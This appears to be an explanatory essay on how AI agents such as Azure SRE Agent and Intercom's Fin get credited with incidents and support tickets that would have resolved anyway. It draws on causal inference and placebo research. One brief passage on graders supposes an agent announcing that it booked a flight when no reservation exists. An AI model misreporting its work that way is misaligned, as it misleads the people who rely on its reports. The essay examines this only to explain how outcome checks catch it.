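# Crediting AI agents with fixes for problems that would have resolved anyway

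## How a problem that clears by itself becomes an agent's success

An AI agent is an AI system that takes several steps, in software or in a conversation, to reach a goal. Companies now use agents to restart failing services, answer customers' complaints and correct other agents' mistakes, and they record how often the problem was gone afterwards. Some of these problems would have ended anyway, so a company that counts every problem that ended gives the agent too much credit. Working out how much credit the agent deserves is partly a statistical question and partly a practical one, since finding out what would have happened without the agent costs money and sometimes means leaving a problem alone.

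Microsoft describes an ordinary case in its documentation for Azure SRE Agent, which looks after software running in Microsoft's cloud. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping services running.) At 3:47 in the morning, an alert fires for high memory use on a service. The agent acknowledges the alert and finds that memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30. Nobody has deployed new code recently, and the agent's stored notes include an incident from January 2026 in which a restart cleared up a similar problem. The agent recommends a restart. A person approves it, or the agent proceeds without approval if the customer has put it in autonomous mode. Memory use drops to 42%, and the incident is recorded as resolved.

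The restart probably did lower the memory figure, since restarting a program frees the memory it was holding, but the service may not have needed a restart. Suppose a nightly reporting job had started at 1:30 and was due to finish at 4:00. Memory would have fallen by itself thirteen minutes after the alert, and the record would look the same. The record of the January incident also doesn't show whether a restart was needed, yet that incident now serves as evidence for the next restart.

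### What goes into the record

The restart is the *intervention*, the action whose effect is in question. The closed alert is the *success signal*, the observation treated as success in a log or benchmark. For a coding agent, the signal is usually a passing test. In customer support, it may be just that the customer doesn't write back.

A *verifier*, which can be a program, another AI model or a person, judges whether the state after an attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a 2026 guide for developers, calls this a "grader" and separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent can finish a conversation by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Checking the database catches the agent if nobody booked the flight. But if the traveller's assistant had booked the seat an hour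 earlier, the reservation would be there and the agent would get credit for the assistant's work. Starting a test from an empty database rules this out, but in live use a reservation may already exist.

The *deployment log* is the running record of what an agent did in real use. For each action, Microsoft's log holds the agent's identity, the operation, the time, the diagnosis that led to it, and the result. A dashboard then totals the incidents, including an "Agent mitigated" count, which Microsoft defines as the incidents the agent resolved autonomously. It also shows each response plan's success rate beside the plan's autonomy level, which is how much the agent may do before a person must approve or review it.

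Microsoft's *Operations Hub in Azure SRE Agent* describes a dashboard tab meant to answer the right question, "Is the agent actually helping during incidents?" The tab shows the engineering hours saved, the share of incidents resolved, the agent's median time to a fix alongside the human median, and a quality rating. The human median comes closest to a baseline, but the two medians only compare fixes by the agent with fixes by people, quite possibly on incidents of different difficulty. No figure on the tab comes from incidents that everyone left alone. Microsoft also reports more than 1,300 agents at work on its own services and more than 35,000 incidents mitigated, again with no figures for incidents left alone.

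### Three routes to unearned credit

The simplest case is *spontaneous recovery*, in which the problem ends without the intervention. *Azure Monitor in Azure SRE Agent* (Suri, 2026) gives everyday examples: a program that runs out of memory during a burst of traffic, a service that slows down briefly while a neighbouring one updates, and a scheduled job that times out once. Operations teams know these problems well and buy software that ignores them. *Noise Reduction*, a help page from the alerting-software company PagerDuty, describes a feature that delays notifications for "transient alerts", which typically resolve on their own, to give them time to do so. An agent that acts within seconds would be credited with fixing each one. A later section covers how often this happens in practice.

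Many problems don't clear by themselves. In the same article, Suri describes deliberately giving an application the wrong password for its data store. The alert fired seven times over 35 minutes. The agent traced the errors to the password, fetched the correct one, installed it and restarted the affected programs. A wrong password doesn't correct itself, so the agent deserves nearly all the credit. But this repair and a needless restart during a traffic spike each count as one success.

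*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of a measurement picked for being extreme to be closer to average the next time. It can happen without any fault. For example, a checkout page's response time may vary from minute to minute, and only a bad reading triggers the alert that starts the agent. The agent clears a cache, the next reading is better, and the log records a success.

Kypri (2020), in *Interpretation of within-group change in randomised trials*, explains the arithmetic using alcohol research, where a study may admit only people who score 8 or more on a drinking questionnaire. Some of them are having an unusually bad month and will score lower next time. The study excludes people below the cut-off whose scores will rise, so their increases can't offset this drop. Kypri also points out that people tend to seek help when their condition is near its worst, which makes later improvement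 more likely. An alert threshold selects readings in the same way as the questionnaire's cut-off, so some readings that trigger an alert are temporary extremes that will return toward normal on their own.

A short formula gives the size of the effect:

expected next value = mean + r(x − mean)

Here x is the reading that set off the alert and r is the correlation between successive readings. As r falls from 1 to 0, the expected next reading moves from x to the mean. Suppose we measure readings in standard deviations from the mean (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely readings scatter), so that the mean is 0, and set the alert at 2. If a reading of 2.5 comes in and r is 0.4, the next reading will average 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.0, well below the alert level, without any intervention.

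Some readings will still land above the threshold. If readings are normally distributed, the next one scatters around 1.0 with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or about 0.92. The threshold is 1.09 of these smaller standard deviations above the expected value, so the next reading will fall below it about 86% of the time, even if the agent does something useless after each such alert.

That figure depends heavily on r. Memory use rarely fluctuates as much as response times do; readings a minute apart are often nearly identical, and with r at 0.9 the same calculation gives only 28%. The figure also depends on the rule for closing an alert. *How alert events are closed*, from New Relic, another monitoring company, describes alerts that close only after the signal has stayed on the right side of the threshold for a whole recovery period, such as five consecutive minutes.

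A *confounded success signal* is a success signal that something other than the intervention can switch on, such as a timer, a colleague's fix or falling traffic. The problem may still be there when the signal appears. New Relic, for example, puts a time limit on every alert event and closes the event when the limit runs out, even if the signal is still bad. The default is three days for most alerts, and customers can set some as low as five minutes. Without a limit, if a program crashed with an alert open and a new copy took its place, the crashed program's alert would stay open forever. But with a five-minute limit, an agent that restarts something at minute four will appear to have fixed it when the alert closes at minute five.

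Splunk's *Auto-clear alerts* covers alerts that clear because their metric has stopped arriving. This happens when someone retires a server, but also when the agent crashes one. Splunk lists these alerts as "Auto-Cleared" rather than "Cleared", so anyone calculating a success rate can exclude them.

Timestamps can help too, if someone reads them. New Relic backdates an alert's closing time to the start of the recovery period. If response times recover at 4:00, the agent clears the cache at 4:03 and the alert closes at 4:05, the recorded closing time is 4:00, three minutes before the agent acted. Robust Perception's *At what point should you consider an alert resolved?* says more generally that it is unwise to close an incident just because its alert has stopped firing. Its example is Alertmanager, which handles alerts for the open-source monitoring system Prometheus and tracks only whether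 an alert is still firing.

The same thing happens in medicine. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009) lists the natural course of disease, regression to the mean and coincidental changes in a patient's life among the reasons doctors and patients credit useless therapies. The routes also overlap, since falling traffic can both end an overload and close its alert, but they are worth separating because their remedies differ. Watching similar incidents that the agent leaves alone will expose both spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean. It will also expose alerts that close on a timer, because the untouched ones will close on schedule too, but checking whether the service works takes a better signal.

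### Two outcomes for every incident

All three routes involve a comparison that nobody can make directly. An agent's effect on an incident is the difference between what happens if it steps in and what happens if it doesn't, but only one of the two ever happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and illustrated it with a light switch. A person who flicks the switch and sees the light come on feels sure that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That confidence depends on an assumption about how the room behaves when left alone, which would be much harder to justify if the light had been flickering on and off beforehand for no apparent reason. It is similarly hard to justify assuming that an alert would have persisted without the agent if that alert often clears by itself.

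Holland also insists that the effect of a cause is always relative to some alternative, so "without the intervention" needs a definite meaning. It could mean that nobody does anything for ten minutes, that nobody does anything until morning, or that an engineer wakes up and handles the incident. The choice affects how much credit the agent gets, because more incidents will have ended by themselves by morning than after ten minutes. A late cutoff can also be unfair to the agent. If the test is only whether the outage would have ended by morning, an agent that cut it from an hour to three minutes gets no credit.

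Once the alternative and the time of the check are settled, and if every outcome is either a success or a failure, there are four types of case:

| | Succeeds with the intervention | Fails with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without it** | Rescue | Failure either way |
| **Succeeds without it** | Success either way | Harm |

When a log entry is marked as a success, the agent may have fixed a problem that would otherwise have persisted, or the problem may have been going to clear up anyway. An entry marked as a failure could be a problem that nothing the agent did would have solved, or one that would have cleared up if the agent had left it alone.

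The terms rescue and harm come from *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested an agent on household tasks in a text-based simulation. The researchers could stop a run, copy it at that point, and continue it twice with the same model and settings, once with a fresh look at the surroundings and once without. In one set of 106 tasks, they had given the agent an outdated observation. The fresh look rescued 17 of those tasks and harmed 10, so it changed 27 results but raised the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points, or seven tasks.

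A live service, with its customers and its traffic, can't be copied like that. Holland's way out is to give up on the single case and estimate an average. Some incidents get the intervention, others don't, and the difference between the two groups' success rates estimates the average effect, provided the groups are alike to begin with. This calls for two quantities. The *observed success rate*, p1, is the share of cases that end well with the intervention. The *unaided success rate*, p0, is the share that would end well without it. Rescues and successes either way make up p1, while harms and successes either way make up p0. Subtract one from the other and the successes either way cancel:

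p1 − p0 = rescue rate − harm rate

An ordinary deployment log supplies p1 and has nothing in it about p0.

### A hundred incidents

In 100 incidents with p1 at 0.90 and p0 at 0.70, the log would contain 90 successes. Without the agent, 70 of the incidents would have ended well, so the net gain is 20. The agent may have rescued more than 20, because the net gain is the number it rescued minus the number it caused to fail. For example, if it rescued 25 incidents and caused 5 to fail, the net gain would still be 20, and 65 of the 90 successes would have happened anyway.

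That is one possibility. Thirty incidents would have failed without the agent, and it may have rescued every one of them, while wrecking 10 of the 70 that were going to be fine. The log would show 90 successes in that case as well. Both rates are the same in every column here:

| Type of case | Fewest rescues | If the two outcomes were unrelated | Most rescues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 20 | 27 | 30 |
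| Harm | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Success either way | 70 | 63 | 60 |
| Failure either way | 10 | 3 | 0 |

Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025) give the general limits in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*. The rescue rate is at least p1 − p0 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of p1 and 1 − p0. A randomised trial can determine both success rates and still leave the rescue rate uncertain, because no incident can be observed both with and without the agent. The middle column assumes that an incident's outcome with the agent is unrelated to its outcome without, which the three statisticians consider almost always unrealistic. Easy incidents presumably tend to be resolved with or without the agent, and hard ones tend to stay unresolved either way. If so, the number of rescues is between 20 and 27.

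If Microsoft's 35,000 mitigated incidents had come from services with these invented rates, about 7,800 to 11,700 of them would have been rescues. The true number could be far higher or lower, and we can't find it by counting successes.

The split may not matter if the net gain is 20 either way. In *Counterfactual harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2026) object to defining harm by comparing two outcomes of the same case. One reason is that even a randomised trial can't establish how the outcomes pair up. Another is that the definition can produce circular rankings. In their example, tuberculosis patients can have no treatment, strong antibiotics or weak antibiotics. If an option is no worse than another when at least as many patients benefit as suffer, strong antibiotics are no worse than no treatment, and weak antibiotics are no worse than strong ones. But compared directly with no treatment, weak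 antibiotics leave at least two thirds of the patients worse off. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to assign a value to each outcome and compare the averages.

Their circle depends on graded outcomes; the example has six, from death to a full cure without side effects. It can't arise when the only outcomes are success and failure, because rescues then outnumber harms exactly when p1 exceeds p0. An operator deciding whether to run an agent at all therefore needs only the net gain, as long as success and failure capture everything the operator cares about. An operator who wants to improve the agent has more reason to count rescues and harms separately. Ten harms would be ten incidents the agent should have left alone, and if those incidents share a recognisable feature, the operator can tell the agent not to intervene when it sees that feature.

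### The corrected score

People often want a single number that takes the free successes out. The usual candidate divides the net gain by the room for improvement:

corrected score = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

For the 100 incidents, the corrected score is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. Whether or not the agent did any harm, this means failures fell by two thirds, from 30 to 10. It also means the agent fixed two thirds of the 30 incidents that needed help, but only if it did no harm, since only then does the net gain equal the number of rescues. If it may have done harm, the limits above put the share rescued anywhere from 67% to 100%, so the corrected score is the minimum.

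Both readings require p0 and p1 to describe the same mix of incidents, judged by the same signal after the same interval. Small errors in p0 can change the score a lot. With p1 fixed at 0.90, the score is 0.80 if 50% of the incidents would have cleared unaided, 0.33 if 85% would have, and zero if 90% would have.

The correction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one agent handles mostly traffic spikes and succeeds 95% of the time, but 90% of its incidents would have cleared anyway. Another handles wrong passwords and succeeds 60% of the time, and none of its incidents would have cleared without help. The first agent has the higher raw success rate, but its corrected score is 0.50, compared with 0.60 for the second. Per hundred incidents, the first agent resolves 5 more than would have cleared anyway, and the second resolves 60 more.

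## The case for counting every resolved problem

Many people who buy or sell AI agents credit the agent with every case that ends well, without accounting for p0, the chance that the problem would have resolved anyway. Someone locked out of an account wants to get back in, and gains nothing from learning that the lock would have expired by itself at noon. Checking how a case ended is also easy, whereas estimating p0 means guessing what would have happened without the agent. The seller and the buyer would probably prefer different guesses, but both can look up how many cases ended well.

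That matters most when the number determines a bill. In *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), Darragh Curran, chief technology officer of the software company Intercom, defends charging for its support agent, Fin, by result. He calls this pricing "grounded in results, not activity" and points out that it ties Intercom's revenue to Fin's performance. A competitor, HubSpot, also switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation, according to CMSWire's *HubSpot Shifts Breeze AI Agents to Pay Per Result Pricing*. At the 65% resolution rate CMSWire gives, 100 conversations would cost $32.50 instead of $100, and the buyer would pay nothing for the 35 left unresolved.

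### How Fin counts a resolution

Fin answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone, and can carry out tasks such as refunds. Intercom renamed itself after the agent in May 2026, and Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of the company in September. Salesforce puts Fin's average resolution rate at 76%, up from the 67% that Curran reported in March. The average covers only conversations in which Fin had a chance to answer, according to Fin's *Improve customer engagement with the #1 AI Agent*. If a company gives Fin a chance to answer in half of its conversations, a 76% resolution rate means Fin resolves 38% of all its conversations.

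Fin costs $0.99 per resolution. A resolution is *confirmed* when the customer replies that the answer helped, even with just "Ok thanks". It is *assumed* when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help, and 24 hours of silence is enough. The company cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for help, even in a later billing period. It also charges nothing when Fin has only answered a greeting, or when the customer goes quiet after Fin asks a clarifying question. But it charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the buyer designed to end with a handover to a person, so a paid "outcome" no longer has to be a solved problem.

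Competitors define a resolution differently. Zendesk waits 72 hours and then uses a language model to assess from the conversation whether the agent satisfied the request. It charges for resolutions that pass this check, which it calls "verified", but not for the rest, which it calls "contained". In HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a resolution requires a reply that shares a source or performs an action, followed by 72 hours in which the visitor doesn't ask for a person.

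| | Fin | Zendesk | HubSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 24 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who judges a silent customer's case | Nobody | A language model | Nobody |
| Customer leaves silently after a bad answer | Resolved, $0.99 | Contained and free, if the model spots the bad answer | Resolved, $0.50 |
| Staff step in before the customer asks | Resolved | Not resolved by the agent | Resolved |

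Suppose a customer asks on Monday where a refund is, gets an answer, and emails again in the same thread on Friday because the money hasn't come. Fin removes its charge for Monday. HubSpot still counts Monday's conversation as resolved, and charges again if its agent resolves the reopened conversation.

A seller can also change the definition later. In April 2026 Zendesk published a marketing article arguing that companies shouldn't count a timed-out chat as a resolution. In May it began including contained resolutions in the resolution rate on its customers' dashboards (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If 100 conversations include 45 verified resolutions and 15 contained ones, the rate rises from 45% to 60% without the agent doing anything differently. Zendesk does show the two kinds separately and still charges only for the verified ones. But it also recalculated up to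 two years of old records, so customers will see a higher rate for last year than they saw at the time.

Fin's own guide for buyers, *AI Resolution Rate*, warns that "resolved" has no standard definition and that the choice of definition can move a reported rate by 20 to 30 percentage points. These companies mostly check whether the customer wrote back, even though it may be easy to check whether the problem is gone.

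### What silence can mean

A customer who stops writing may have got the right answer, but may also have given up, worked out the solution alone, or got help from a colleague. Fin counts all of these as assumed resolutions. The company says in its guide that buyers pay only when "the problem is actually solved", but acknowledges on its pricing page that it charges when a frustrated customer gets an answer and leaves. It doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, by Sher, describes an odder case. Some buyers have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person and then goes quiet without supplying the information, the company still charges for a resolution.

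Buyers have complained about this on the company's forum. One of them, bosbeest (2025), works for a firm that supplies photo equipment to theme parks and museums, where a breakdown leaves annoyed visitors queuing. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, bosbeest says that when Fin gave a wrong answer, staff stepped in before the customer had asked for a person, and Fin got the credit. The same happened when a server became overloaded. Staff replied at once to the affected customers that they knew about the fault and were working on it, and bosbeest says each of these replies cost about a dollar as a Fin resolution, although Fin's advice had not ended the outage.

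In a later complaint, *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, bosbeest (2025) reviewed four weeks of tickets. Fin had taken part in 40 and was credited with resolving 16, but bosbeest judged that it hadn't solved 9 of those. That lowers its resolution rate from the recorded 40% to 17.5%, or 7 of 40. (The post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip.) Intercom had announced that a reply from staff would cancel the charge, but its employees then told bosbeest that the announcement was a mistake. Sher's rules still count a resolution if Fin has answered the customer and the customer hasn't asked for more help when a colleague joins.

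Wright (2026), in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, makes a similar complaint about more complex or personal queries, without giving a count. These posts show that the rules can produce false successes, but not how often they do, since satisfied buyers have little reason to start a thread. Other users report better experiences. In *How do you improve your confirmed resolution rate?*, one estimates that at least a third of assumed resolutions were correct answers that the customer hadn't bothered to confirm. Another replied to evidueMaker (2026), in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, that audits of about 2,000 conversations a month typically turned up only a handful of wrongly credited ones. (The person who started that thread was thinking of selling such audits, and said so.)

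Fin's refund applies when the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer telephones instead, or emails a different address, the first resolution still counts. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked the company to report how many customers open a new conversation within a chosen time after a resolution, and the company marked the request as released in June. This figure should reveal some bad answers, but it will miss customers who gave up for good. It also can't distinguish customers Fin helped from those who found the solution alone, because neither group comes back.

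### Two agents with the same baseline

Someone choosing between two agents may not need p0 at all. If both agents work on the same cases, the same share of those cases would have ended well anyway, and the subtraction removes it:

(p1 of agent A − p0) − (p1 of agent B − p0) = p1 of agent A − p1 of agent B

Each live conversation normally goes to only one agent, so testing agents on "the same cases" in practice means dividing conversations between them at random. The company reports in its guide that Fin resolved 73% of conversations in tests run by customers, compared with 49% for Decagon and 50% for Forethought, two competing agents. If the testers split the conversations fairly and used the same definition of "resolved" for both agents, Fin's lead over Decagon is 24 points whatever p0 is.

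This is right, and it is enough for many everyday decisions, such as whether to install a new version. But a buyer can't tell from Fin's lead how many resolutions either agent adds. If no problems would have been resolved without an agent, Fin adds 73 resolutions per hundred conversations and Decagon adds 49. If 40% would have been, Fin adds 33 and Decagon adds 9. At 49%, Decagon adds nothing, though a buyer comparing the two agents would still see it as a respectable second choice.

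The price depends on p0 too. A buyer pays for every resolution but gains only the additional ones, so

price per additional resolution = $0.99 × p1 / (p1 − p0)

At Fin's average of 76%, and ignoring fixed fees, this is $2.09 if p0 is 40% and $4.70 if p0 is 60%.

A support manager might reply that without Fin, a person would have answered these customers, at a cost the company estimates at $6 to $12 per conversation. On this view, Fin deserves credit for the labour it saves, even if the problem was about to go away. That comparison is reasonable, but it also needs checking. The company calculates that a business with 50,000 conversations a month, each costing $8, would save about $2.5 million a year by moving 60% of them to Fin. This assumes that staff would have handled all 30,000 conversations at full cost. If 6,000 of the customers would have found the answer or given up before anyone reached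 them, the saving falls to just under $2 million.

The ranking can also be wrong if the success signal favours one agent. Suppose agent A solves 60 of 100 problems, while 10 other customers leave in silence and 30 ask for a person. Agent B solves 50, but it is so tiresome that 30 other customers leave in silence and only 20 ask for a person. Counting silence as success gives A 70% and B 80%, so the worse agent ranks higher even though both had identical customers and the same p0.

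Counting only confirmed resolutions avoids crediting an agent for driving people away. Fin reports that Apex 2.0, the latest model behind its agent, produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0, which is better evidence than a rise in assumed resolutions would be. This method still favours agents that are better at getting people to say thanks, but that seems a smaller problem.

Agents also don't share a baseline when they handle different cases. In a testimonial on the company's website, a manager at Aspire says its resolution rate rose from around 15% with HubSpot's bot to 40% with Fin. Fin may well be the better agent, but Aspire used one after the other, so the questions may have changed in between. HubSpot and Fin's maker also count resolutions differently.

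### Time saved

An agent can help even when recovery is certain, as with the outage that an agent cut from an hour to three minutes and Microsoft's autonomous network repair, which a later section describes. People who favour counting every resolution are right to object to a method that gives no credit for the time saved.

Counting resolutions doesn't measure that time either. Imagine a customer waiting for a password-reset email while the mail system runs 20 minutes late. One agent gets the customer in by another route after a minute. A second agent suggests checking the spam folder, and the email arrives on schedule at minute 20. Each agent gets one resolution. The fair measure is

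time saved = time to unaided recovery − time to recovery with the agent

which is 19 minutes for the first agent and zero for the second. At a theme park with a queue at the photo stand, those 19 minutes are worth money.

The speed figures that companies publish usually don't measure how long a customer's problem lasted. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* credits Fin with cutting response times from 30 minutes to seconds, but a customer can get a reply within seconds and still have the problem an hour later. CMSWire reports that HubSpot's agent cuts resolution time by 39%, which is closer to the right measure. But the comparison is presumably with service before the agent, when some customers' problems may have ended while they waited for a reply. Assumed resolutions don't help, because a customer who goes silent doesn't report when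 the problem ended.

Measuring unaided recovery, whether as a rate or as a time, means keeping the agent away from some people who want help. Defenders of the simple count rightly object to this drawback, which a later section quantifies. It is a good reason to try the measurement first on minor problems, and perhaps to delay the agent by a few minutes instead of withholding it altogether. But a buyer who credits Fin with all 76 resolutions in a hundred is assuming that p0 is zero, and the drawback of measuring p0 doesn't support that assumption.

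## The case for an untreated comparison group

People who run clinical trials would choose some cases at random to leave alone, a group they call the *untreated arm*. They would credit an agent only with the difference between its success rate and that of the untreated arm. The untreated arm's success rate estimates p0, the share of cases that would have resolved anyway, which is not reported alongside Fin's 76%.

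Much of the argument for an untreated comparison group comes from a dispute about placebos that began in 1955. The researcher who started it was trying to make medicine more rigorous, but he still credited a treatment with recoveries that would mostly have happened anyway.

### Beecher's 35%

A placebo is a treatment that resembles the real one but lacks the part thought to work, such as a pill made of milk sugar. *The Powerful Placebo* (Beecher, 1955) pooled 15 studies in which 1,082 patients took placebos for complaints including headaches, seasickness, colds and pain after surgery. On average, 35.2% of them got satisfactory relief. In its own pain studies, Beecher's group counted relief as satisfactory if at least half the pain had gone at both 45 and 90 minutes.

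Beecher concluded that the placebos had caused the relief. The figure was also fairly steady across different conditions, which suggested to him a common mechanism. He drew a sensible lesson for drug research, that a doctor's impression that a drug works is worth little until the drug has beaten a placebo in a blinded trial, where neither doctor nor patient knows who got which. But he didn't test the placebo against no treatment. He counted the patients who felt better after taking a placebo without counting how many would have felt better after taking nothing, as people with colds eventually do.

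His article does mention one experiment with an untreated comparison. Researchers measured stomach acid in one patient 13 times after a placebo and 13 times after nothing. The acid fell eight times with the placebo and four times without it. Anyone who saw only the placebo results would have credited the placebo with all eight falls. With so few measurements, even the difference of four could easily be chance.

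McDonald, Mazzuca and McCabe (1983), in *How much of the placebo 'effect' is really statistical regression?*, argued that most of the improvement credited to placebos is regression to the mean. For 15 blood tests, they estimated how much regression alone would improve the next result when doctors select patients whose results are 3 standard deviations above the mean. The median improvement was 9.5%, with 3.8% for chloride and 37.3% for phosphorus. Senn (1988), in a letter under the same title, corrected their formula for the expected change, but these figures come from data. McDonald and colleagues also compared older trials, which were open to regression, with newer ones designed to guard against it. Placebo patients improved markedly in the older trials, but in the newer ones the median change was 0.3%, which they couldn't distinguish from zero.

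Kienle and Kiene (1997), in *The powerful placebo effect*, re-examined Beecher's 15 studies and found no evidence of a placebo effect in any of them. Patients could have improved because their symptoms fluctuated or because they were getting other treatment, and some may have reported relief out of politeness. Kienle and Kiene thought there had most likely been no placebo effect at all, but the evidence doesn't support going that far, because improvement in a placebo group is compatible with a large effect or with none.

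To find out whether a placebo helps patients who might have improved anyway, researchers can give some patients a placebo and others nothing. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2001), in *Is the Placebo Powerless?*, found 114 usable trials that had randomly assigned patients to these two groups, covering 40 conditions. Most of the trials were designed to test another treatment and included both groups for comparison. When the outcome was recorded only as good or bad, patients on a placebo had 0.95 times the untreated patients' risk of a bad outcome, a difference that could have been chance. Placebos did better on graded scales of subjective symptoms. In the pain trials, they lowered pain by 6.5 points more than no treatment on a 100-point scale. On graded objective measurements, the effect was about a third as large as on subjective ones and could have been chance.

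Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche (2010), in *Placebo interventions for all clinical conditions*, repeated the analysis with 202 trials covering 60 conditions. The ratio for good-or-bad outcomes was 0.93, just far enough from 1 to be statistically significant. The effect on pain ranged from negligible to clinically important, even among the better trials. Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche rated only 16 of the 202 trials as having a low risk of bias.

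This ratio gives a rough idea of how far off Beecher was. About 65 of every 100 patients in his studies got no satisfactory relief from a placebo. Dividing 65 by 0.93 suggests that about 70 would have gone without relief if untreated. So about 30 of his 35 successes would have happened anyway, and the placebo produced about 5. A p1 of 35% with a p0 of 30% is a very different finding from the one that made Beecher's article famous, though the exact numbers are uncertain because the later trials covered different conditions.

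### What each group isolates

A trial with three arms can separate the causes that Beecher ran together. Researchers assign patients at random to no treatment, a placebo or the active treatment, and measure everyone before and after:

change in the untreated arm = natural course + regression to the mean

placebo arm − untreated arm = placebo effect

active arm − placebo arm = specific effect of the treatment

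The untreated patients improve only because of the usual course of their illness and the way the trial selected them, though being observed may also change how they behave or what they report. Patients on a placebo are subject to the same influences, but also believe they may be getting treatment. Patients on the active treatment have the drug or the operation as well.

The subtraction assumes that these parts add together. A placebo might instead speed up natural healing, or a drug might work better in patients who expect it to. *Contextual effects* (Saueressig, Pedder and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping the additive model unless there is real evidence against it and the error would matter to the analysis.

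Beard, Rees and colleagues (2018), in *Arthroscopic subacromial decompression for subacromial shoulder pain (CSAW)*, used the design to test a common operation in which a surgeon removes bone and tissue from a painful shoulder. Patients at 32 British hospitals had the operation, a sham operation in which the surgeon only looked inside the joint, or no treatment. According to NEJM Journal Watch, average shoulder scores six months later were 32.7 after the operation, 34.2 after the sham and 29.4 with no treatment, where higher is better. All three groups had improved. Removing the bone had no detectable benefit, and patients who had either kind of surgery scored only three to five points higher than untreated patients, which is too small a difference to matter clinically. A surgeon who followed only patients given the real operation would have seen them improve and would probably have recommended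 it to the next patient.

Even that small gap may not be a placebo effect. CME30's *Common shoulder surgery may offer no additional benefit in reducing shoulder pain* lists other explanations from the researchers. For example, the surgical patients had physiotherapy and instructions to rest, and the untreated patients may have felt worse because they had been passed over.

Researchers distinguish the *placebo response*, which is all the improvement that follows a placebo, from the *placebo effect*, which is the part that the placebo causes. Benedetti (2025), in *The concept of placebo/nocebo response and effect*, points out that nearly all clinical trials measure only the response, because they have no untreated arm. This is fine for a drug company, which only needs to know whether its drug beats a placebo. But it is a mistake to read the response as an effect, as Beecher did. Saueressig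 and colleagues found four recent meta-analyses that made this mistake. Eight others divided the improvement in the placebo group by the improvement in the treated group and called the result the share due to context, such as the patient's expectations and the doctor's manner. These reviews put the share at 50 to 75% for pain, but the numerator includes improvement that would have happened without treatment.

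An agent's success rate in a deployment log is likewise a response, not an effect.

### Thirty-seven trials with three arms

*Spontaneous improvement in randomised clinical trials* (Krogsbøll, Hróbjartsson and Gøtzsche, 2009) is the fullest attempt to divide up the credit. It uses the three-armed trials from the placebo review that measured patients on a graded scale both before and after treatment. These 37 trials covered 2,900 patients and eight conditions. The treatments were psychological in 17 trials (hypnosis, for example), physical in 15 (often acupuncture) and drugs in only 5.

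To combine different scales, they expressed each improvement in standard deviations. Untreated patients improved by 0.24, patients on a placebo by 0.44 and treated patients by 1.01. Spontaneous improvement (in which they included regression to the mean) therefore accounts for 24% of the improvement a doctor would see in treated patients (0.24/1.01), the placebo effect for another 20%, and the treatment itself for the remaining 56%.

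The average hides large differences between conditions:

| Condition | Untreated | Placebo | Active treatment | Untreated as a share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 0.63 | 1.02 | 1.39 | 45% |
| Smoking | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 40% |
| Depression | 0.44 | 0.54 | 1.27 | 35% |
| Phobia | 0.39 | 0.85 | 1.15 | 34% |
| Acute pain | 0.53 | 0.48 | 2.12 | 25% |
| Chronic pain | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 12% |
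| Obesity | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 4% |
| Insomnia | −0.03 | 0.31 | 1.06 | none |

Without treatment, people with nausea got much better and people with insomnia didn't improve. A single discount of 24% would therefore give insomnia treatments too little credit and nausea treatments too much. An operator who applied one discount to every kind of incident would make the same error.

The last column also depends on how well the treatment works. Untreated patients with acute pain improved more than untreated smokers did, but their share is lower because the pain treatments achieved more. The share is also not a p0, so 24% can't be used in the formula for an agent's net gain. It is a fraction of an average improvement and doesn't measure how many patients recovered.

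Krogsbøll and colleagues acknowledge several limits. A quarter of the eligible trials didn't report the necessary data. Some figures for individual conditions come from very few people, such as 28 untreated patients with phobias, and the overall untreated figure of 0.24 could plausibly be as low as 0.12 or as high as 0.36. The active treatments also looked suspiciously good given how many of the trials tested acupuncture, which the three researchers had elsewhere found to be barely better than sham acupuncture.

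The bigger difficulty is that untreated patients know they are untreated. Most of the outcomes were subjective, and untreated patients who feel deprived may describe their symptoms more negatively, while patients on a placebo may exaggerate their progress to please the doctor. Both biases would make spontaneous improvement look smaller than it is and the placebo effect look larger. The figures were very similar whether patients or observers did the scoring, which is somewhat reassuring, but observers scored only 11 of the 37 trials.

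Estimates can differ widely when the untreated patients come from other studies. Kirsch's *Placebo Effect in the Treatment of Depression and Anxiety* describes an analysis that compared placebo groups in antidepressant trials with untreated groups in psychotherapy studies. Spontaneous improvement accounted for 25% of the response to the drug and the placebo effect for 50%, compared with 35% and 8% in Krogsbøll and colleagues' figures for depression. Neither estimate settles the matter for depression. Krogsbøll and colleagues' untreated patients came from the same trials as the others, but there were only 42 of them. Kirsch's placebo patients and untreated patients came from different studies and may have differed in ways that affected their recovery. Taking p0 for an agent from another company's incidents carries the same risk.

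### When both groups improve

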